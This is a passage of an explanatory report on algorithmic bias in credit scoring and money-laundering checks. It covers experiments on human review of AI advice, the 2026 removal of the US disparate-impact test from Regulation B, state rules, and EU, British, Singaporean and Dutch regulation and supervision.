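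Gaudeul and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job, and earned money according to how the chosen applicants had performed in a game or an arithmetic test. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told them which kind they had.

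The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They favoured women and Germans when they had no advice, and men and Germans when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the difference between men and women but not the one between Germans and Italians. So the professionals reduced the effect of biased advice without eliminating it, and they also overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

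*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), a risk score didn't make people's decisions about defendants awaiting trial more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap.

Reviewers did better in two studies of people at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where the software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. Staff decisions were closer to the correct score, which they hadn't seen, than to the displayed one. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommendations raised a measure of gender fairness from at most 0.70 to about 0.8, but did not remove the bias.

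One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff knew things about the families that the score didn't reflect, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment saw only the six characteristics that the generic AI had also used. This fits a lending case study by HIIG, a German internet research institute, which found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. An employee who sees only the model's score and its inputs has little basis for correcting the score, whereas a loan officer who can phone the applicant may learn why she missed a payment.

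Some lenders might send staff only the cases the model is uncertain about. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models may be least certain about groups with little training data, so staff would judge members of those groups more often. A loan officer might then accept a mistaken refusal despite the warning that the model was uncertain, or refuse someone the model would have approved.

Analysts who review money-laundering alerts can get extra information by asking the customer. But they see only the people the system flagged, and being questioned is part of the burden on those customers. Suppose a model wrongly flags 200 people from one group and 400 from another of the same size. If analysts dismiss 90% of the false alerts in each group, 20 and 40 people remain flagged, and the ratio is still two to one. If they dismiss only 80% in the second group, perhaps because its members explain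 themselves in a second language, 80 remain and the ratio rises to four to one. A bank could test whether its analysts treat groups alike by giving two of them the same sample of alerts, with the customers' names removed from one copy.

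## What the law and the supervisors require

Starting in the 1970s, American regulators applied to lending the principle that a neutral rule with unequal effects can be illegal. The monitors at Upstart relied on this principle when they looked for a fairer model because Black applicants' approval rate had fallen below 90% of white applicants' rate. The federal government has now dropped the principle, though several states have kept it. European law still forbids indirect discrimination, but the EU has postponed its detailed rules on credit-scoring AI until December 2027.

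### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. It covers loans to businesses as well as to individuals. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer lending, sets out the details in Regulation B.

A lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), an advocacy group, reminded Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August that this duty also covers decisions made with AI. The CFPB rewrote parts of Regulation B in 2026 but did not change this duty.

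Lenders find it harder to give a true reason for a decision when a machine-learning model made it. With a scorecard, the lender can list the inputs that lowered the applicant's score the most. A model made of many decision trees combines the inputs. If a short credit history counts against people only when their income is also low, either one could be the reason. The lender needs a second calculation to work out how much each input contributed, and different methods can rank different inputs highest.

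Even an accurate reason for refusal concerns only the applicant's own file. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 150 of 1,000 white applicants, and correctly tells all 450 that their credit history is too short. None of them can see that the lender refuses Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. To find that out, somebody would need data on all 2,000 applicants and a legal reason to examine it.

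### The end of the federal effects test

Until 2026, Regulation B included a disparate impact test, also called the effects test. It had three steps and did not require proof that the lender intended to discriminate. In an invented example, a lender uses the default rate at each applicant's college, as Earnest did, and approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. First, a regulator or applicant shows that the input causes much of the gap. Next, the lender shows that the input meets a legitimate business need, for instance because the model's AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.70 without it. The regulator or applicant can still win by showing that another method meets the need as well with a smaller gap. If using graduates' average income instead keeps the AUC at 0.74 and raises Black approvals to 53%, the lender has to switch.

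In an executive order of 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to start repealing the rules behind them (*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, Federal Register, 2025). According to the law firm Hinshaw, three federal regulators of banks and credit unions then stopped examining lenders for disparate impact, and the CFPB said it would no longer use the concept in supervision or enforcement. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the disparate-impact test from Regulation B. It allowed 32 days for comments and received more than 60,000. It issued the final rule, substantially unchanged, on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

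Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no effects test. The new official commentary, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, still forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". American courts generally take intention in discrimination law to mean acting because of the effect on a group, not just knowing about it. Skewed labels, thin files and learned proxies all produce gaps that nobody intended. So a lender that finds its model has reconstructed race from other inputs, and keeps the model because it predicts well, would probably comply.

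The CFPB also reduced the data available to outsiders. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed prices, reasons for refusal and the finer categories of race and ethnicity from the records that lenders must report on small-business loans. The CFPB's reason was that collecting this information would raise the cost of credit.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil-rights organisation), another advocacy group and two companies sued the CFPB on 27 May. One of the companies, SolasAI, sells software that tests lending models for bias, so it has a commercial interest in the old rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case. The two sides are due to exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027, so the new Regulation B will apply at least until then.

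### The argument over disparate impact

The lawsuit depends on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) quotes the CFPB's view that the text lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other statutes. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in housing in 2015 partly because the Fair Housing Act contains a phrase describing a result, which the lending act lacks. It forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

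NCLC replies that the Supreme Court had already read similar words to cover effects in *Griggs*, its 1971 employment ruling, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the lending rules. Congress later amended the Act several times without objecting to how regulators read it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the complaint that began the lawsuit, likewise relies on fifty years of consistent practice. The history supports the plaintiffs, but their comparison with *Griggs* is weaker than it looks, because the employment statute also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" people, a phrase the lending law lacks. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

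The dispute over wording is also a dispute about fairness. The executive order argues that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' results differ. It says this pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race and treats people as members of groups. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) answers that the test doesn't require a lender to disadvantage anybody, and that the CFPB couldn't produce a concrete example of the harm it described.

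"Presumption" describes the old lending rule poorly, because the rule let a lender defend a gap between groups by showing a business need. At Upstart, one of the less discriminatory models predicted default as well as the company's own. But the objection about race has some merit, because a lender that compares models by their approval rates for Black and white applicants is taking race into account, even if the model it chooses does not use race as an input. Equal approval rates can also conflict with accurate pricing, as they did at the platform that Coots and colleagues audited.

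Disparate impact was the only part of federal lending law that covered unintended gaps between groups. Bhutta and colleagues found that mortgage lenders treat similar applicants nearly alike, so a ban on disparate treatment would catch little in that market. If credit scores themselves unfairly disadvantage some groups, for example by ignoring rent payments, federal lending law outside housing no longer offers a way to challenge this unless the courts reject the CFPB's reading.

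In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Mortgage applicants can still sue under the Fair Housing Act. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules under that Act (Federal Register (2026)), but the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Act allows disparate-impact claims doesn't depend on those rules.

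### What the states have kept

New York's financial regulator wrote to the firms it supervises on 22 April 2026, the day the CFPB issued its rule. According to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies' fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026), it reminded them that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful under state law. New Jersey has detailed regulations applying disparate impact to lending. LexBlog's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) also lists Massachusetts, California and Illinois among the states that can pursue such cases. Massachusetts had already settled one with Earnest. The article warns lenders that much of the legal risk has moved to the states.

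A lender that operates nationwide will therefore probably keep testing its models, because using one model in New Jersey and another in Texas is awkward. That would also benefit borrowers in states without disparate impact laws. But a state attorney general has to find out about a model before objecting to it, and the executive order tells the US Attorney General to look for ways to override state disparate impact laws.

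In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which gave companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law will apply from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and sets transparency and documentation requirements for companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. Banks gain less than other companies from the change, because the old law partly exempted financial institutions and the new one doesn't (Cooley's *The new Colorado AI Act*).

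### The OCC's guide for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued its first framework for examining how banks use AI, including in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Following a recent executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence". The framework's 16 components include human oversight, data governance, testing and documentation. The OCC tells examiners to look harder at uses where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A rule-based program that can move money, for instance, may be riskier than a sophisticated model that drafts internal memos.

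The framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of the framework's recommendations describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks usually follow such guidance closely anyway, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

The framework may have little effect on the models that decide most loans because, according to a footnote, it applies mainly to generative AI and to agents, meaning programs that can act on their own. Conventional models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, come under separate guidance on model risk that the OCC and two other regulators revised in April (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)).

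Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) summarises its objections. The group argues that the framework doesn't address the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. It also thinks the framework neglects boards' responsibility and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

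The first objection is only partly right. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and applies whatever the OCC writes, and Morrison Foerster's summary includes a warning that AI can make outcomes harder to explain. The framework does mention boards, but says only that they "may" set limits and name responsible executives. It also says banks needn't define a separate risk appetite for AI, then suggests that boards may establish one, which supports the charge of inconsistency.

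The more important gap is that OCC examiners no longer look for disparate impact. An examiner could therefore follow the framework and check a model's documentation, testing and human oversight without anyone comparing the model's effects on different groups.

### European rules on credit scoring

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct and indirect discrimination by race or ethnic origin in services, including banking. It doesn't cover nationality. Protection against discrimination by nationality, religion or age in banking depends largely on national law. The Dutch equal-treatment act covers nationality and religion in services, but the Dutch act on age discrimination covers only work and vocational training, not banking.

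The AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The provider, which is the company that supplies the system or a bank that builds its own, will have to manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so people can oversee it. Before using the system, a lender will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The provider generally checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor.

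These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

The Act's high-risk class leaves out most of the screening that causes complaints in the Netherlands. The Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include banks' transaction monitoring or sanctions screening, and it excludes face checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. According to the preamble, financial intelligence units' analysis of reports shouldn't be treated as high-risk law enforcement either. So the Act will require a bank to examine the data behind its loan model for bias, but not the data behind the model it uses to choose which customers must explain a €100 transfer.

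Testing for bias requires data on who belongs to which group, and EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnic origin, religion or health. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. A provider may use such data only if it can't find and correct the bias with other data, including artificial data. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems, which could include transaction monitoring.

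The exception permits testing, but Dutch banks don't record customers' ethnic origin. A bank would have to ask volunteers or infer it from names, with the errors that Chen and colleagues measured. Nationality, sex and age aren't on the EU's list of specially protected data. Most banks know their customers' nationalities from identity checks, so they can compare false alerts by nationality now more easily than by ethnic origin.

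### Automated decisions and explanations

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human review it.

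Companies used to avoid this restriction by splitting the work. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders. When an applicant who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it had decided nothing. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Without this ruling, only the lender would have been responsible for the decision, and it lacked the details of the calculation that the bureau held.

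The ruling makes a token human check less useful as a defence, but it doesn't define how strongly a lender must rely on a score to be covered. It probably covers a lender whose staff overturn 2% of refusals, but may not cover one whose staff overturn 30%.

On 27 February 2025 the Court described what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms she could understand. A formula alone would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet might, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If it considers part of the answer a trade secret, it must give that part to a court or data protection authority, which weighs its interests against hers.

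Awa, the nurse from Rotterdam, could learn from such an explanation that she would have got her loan if she earned €200 more a month. She could use that, but it wouldn't show whether the lender requires a higher income from people like her than from other applicants with the same risk.

A revised EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives similar rights to anyone whose creditworthiness a lender assesses with automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. Applicants can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. Lenders may not use the specially protected data or data from social networks in these assessments.

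### Secrecy in money-laundering checks

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to use AI and automated profiling on three conditions. The system may use only data the bank collected for its customer checks. A person must meaningfully review any decision to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, or make the checks stricter or lighter. The customer must be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report to the financial intelligence unit. The regulation also forbids banks from using specially protected data for decisions that would lead to biased or discriminatory outcomes.

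Raising an alert is not among the decisions that need human review. A model may therefore still flag twice as many innocent people from one group as from another, with employees reviewing only what happens after an alert. The experiments on human review suggest that employees would correct part of the difference at best.

The exception for reports also weakens the right to an explanation. Suppose Awa's bank closes her account because a model gave her a high score, partly because the bank had reported two of her relatives. The bank must explain the closure, but the law forbids it to reveal the reports. It can truthfully tell her that it could not establish where some of her money came from, and leave out the reports that led it to ask. She cannot tell that the explanation is incomplete or that her family ties counted against her.

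The secrecy makes sense because a launderer who learns of a report can move his money. The Court's solution for trade secrets in the Austrian case might work here too. The bank would show its full reasoning to a judge or data protection authority, who would check it without revealing it to the customer. But the Court has not decided how far this approach extends to reports.

### Britain and Singapore

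Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination in services, and its definition of race includes nationality. Financial firms may treat people differently by age if any risk assessment they use is based on relevant information from a reliable source. The Act would allow a British bank to use a model like OCBC's money-mule model, which scores older customers as riskier, if it had sound data to support the scores.

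The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat customers, relies on a general rule instead of rules specific to AI. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether some groups get worse results than others. This comes closer than most rules to a duty to measure bias, but the firm chooses the groups and the measures, and reports the results to its own board and, on request, to the FCA. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty.

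Since February 2026, British privacy law has allowed more automated decisions than the GDPR does, though people can still ask for an explanation and human review. For account contracts signed since 28 April 2026, banks generally have to give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account. As in the EU, there are exceptions for cases involving financial crime.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see how AI develops, and asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish practical guidance on consumer protection by the end of the year. The same month, the FCA opened a review, led by its senior official Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The review asked firms and consumers for views on the whole market, so it does not test whether particular models treat customers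 fairly.

Singapore relies mainly on principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published in 2018. Under these, a firm shouldn't systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless it can justify the decision, and it should justify using personal attributes as inputs. MAS then worked with banks and technology companies on a method for applying the principles, and credit scoring was one of the first cases. Under this method, a bank states what the system is for, decides which groups it might harm, chooses a measure of fairness and checks the result against it.

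The method requires the bank to record its choice of fairness measure, which few other regimes do. It leaves that choice to the bank, and the choice matters because no system can satisfy every measure when base rates differ between groups. In November 2025, MAS proposed broader guidelines on managing AI risk, covering inventories of AI systems, assessments of their importance and controls throughout their life cycle.

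### What outsiders can see

Rules against bias work only if somebody can detect it, and each regime reveals different things:

| Rules | Reasons for the customer | Documents for the supervisor | Results by group | Outside audit for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal lending rules | For every refusal | Model records, under non-binding guidance | Published for mortgages only | Not required |
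| EU, credit scoring | On request | Full technical file from December 2027 | Provider checks its data for bias, unpublished | Not required |
| EU, money-laundering checks | On request from July 2027, except on reports | Risk assessments | Not required | Not required |
| Britain | On request for important automated decisions | Board reports on customer outcomes | Firm's own monitoring, unpublished | Not required |
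| Singapore | On request | Model records | Firm's own measure, unpublished | Not required |

Only American mortgage lenders have to publish their decisions along with applicants' race, which is why so much of the best research on bias concerns American mortgages. Yet federal bank examiners no longer ask about disparate impact, which those records are best suited to detect. European law forbids indirect discrimination, but customers and courts seldom have the figures that would reveal it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could rule against ING without statistics only because anyone can read the names on a sanctions list, and a machine-learning model provides no comparable evidence.

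Better Markets has called for independent audits of lending models. These audits would help only if auditors could see the models' results for each group. Auditors who reviewed only a bank's procedures would learn little more than the Dutch supervisors have.

### Whether governance works: the Dutch reviews

DNB examined how 25 banks prevented discrimination in their money-laundering checks in 2024, and examined 26 banks a year later. The second review included payment firms for the first time. DNB (2025) concluded that banks had taken important steps but still had room to improve, particularly on indirect discrimination.

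In the second review, 14 of the 26 banks had a full definition of discrimination. The other 12 would have had difficulty finding discrimination caused by software. A bank that defines discrimination as an employee treating someone worse because of her origin will examine its staff and training, but it will not test for neutral rules that stop mostly people with foreign names.

Many banks also rated the risk of discrimination in automated processes as low. Automation removes some risks, such as rude or prejudiced treatment by an employee, but a model trained on that employee's past reports can apply the employee's judgements to every customer.

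The Dutch markets authority, the AFM, began looking at five large banks in September 2025. Its *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken*, published in May 2026, covers all the banks' services, not just money-laundering checks. The AFM expects a bank's board to have a shared vision for countering discrimination. It expects the bank to be organised to detect and tackle discrimination, to have a culture that supports this, to communicate properly when it investigates customers, and to collect complaints and other signals.

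Each bank rated itself on every expectation, using a five-level scale. At the lowest level, "ad hoc", the bank deals with problems as they arise and nobody is responsible. At the second level it has made somebody responsible, and at the third it has a written policy. At the fourth it monitors whether staff follow the policy, and at the highest it evaluates whether the policy achieves its aims and whether it has unintended effects. The AFM checked the ratings by reviewing documents and visiting each bank.

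All five banks acknowledged that customers experience discrimination, and most said this had taken time. Their directors first saw it as the behaviour of individuals, and only later as something their own decisions and procedures could cause. Nearly all the banks had set up special teams. Codes of conduct often still dealt mainly with discrimination against colleagues. Some banks had shortened their letters to customers to make them clearer, while others found that clearer letters had to be longer.

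The AFM published no scores, so outsiders can't tell which bank is at which level or compare the banks with a later group. More importantly, the scale measures how a bank manages the problem. A bank could reach the fourth level with a written policy, a monthly dashboard and regular board discussions while its monitoring system wrongly flagged people with Turkish surnames four times as often as others. Only the highest level covers effects, and even there the AFM doesn't specify what a bank must measure. The AFM notes that there are few objective measures of discrimination and that the people affected rarely complain.

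The reviews are decent evidence that attention from supervisors changes what banks write down and talk about. Banks improved between DNB's two visits, though by the second they knew what DNB wanted to see. Neither review counted wrongful alerts, refusals or closed accounts by group, so they can't show whether customers are now treated more fairly.

The supervisors also have limited powers to act on their findings. The AFM says it doesn't supervise the ban on discrimination, and DNB's explicit mandate doesn't cover the ban either. The Institute for Human Rights has no routine access to banks' data.

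### A test for risk profiles

The Institute has also published a test for risk profiling, the practice of selecting people for checks by characteristics that supposedly indicate risk. The user first checks whether a profile distinguishes by race or nationality, either openly or through a neutral criterion that affects one group more. If it does, the user has to show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim, that no milder method works as well and that the benefit outweighs the harm, a justification ING failed to provide. Using race itself as a criterion is almost never acceptable. A bank can apply the test to a profile before anyone has complained.

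An invented example shows what a bank would need to know to pass the legal test. Its system selects for questioning the 50,000 customers who deposit more than €3,000 in cash a month. People with a migration background make up 40% of this group but 20% of all customers, so the rule makes an indirect distinction. The bank thoroughly checks random samples of customers above and below the limit, and finds that 0.5% of those above it launder money, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The criterion helps because it selects people who are five times as likely to launder money as other customers.

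The next step is to look for a milder method. If the bank raises the limit to €5,000, it questions 20,000 people, of whom 1% are launderers. It then finds 200 launderers instead of 250 and questions 29,950 fewer innocent people. The last step is to decide whether catching the other 50 launderers justifies questioning those innocent people, a disproportionate share of whom have a migration background.

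Mathematics can't settle that last question, and reasonable people would answer it differently. But a bank can't reach it without checking some customers its rules did not flag and learning which of its reports were right. Dutch banks mostly do neither on the scale required. Because the law puts the burden of justification on the bank, not having this evidence should count against it, except where only the authorities hold the evidence.
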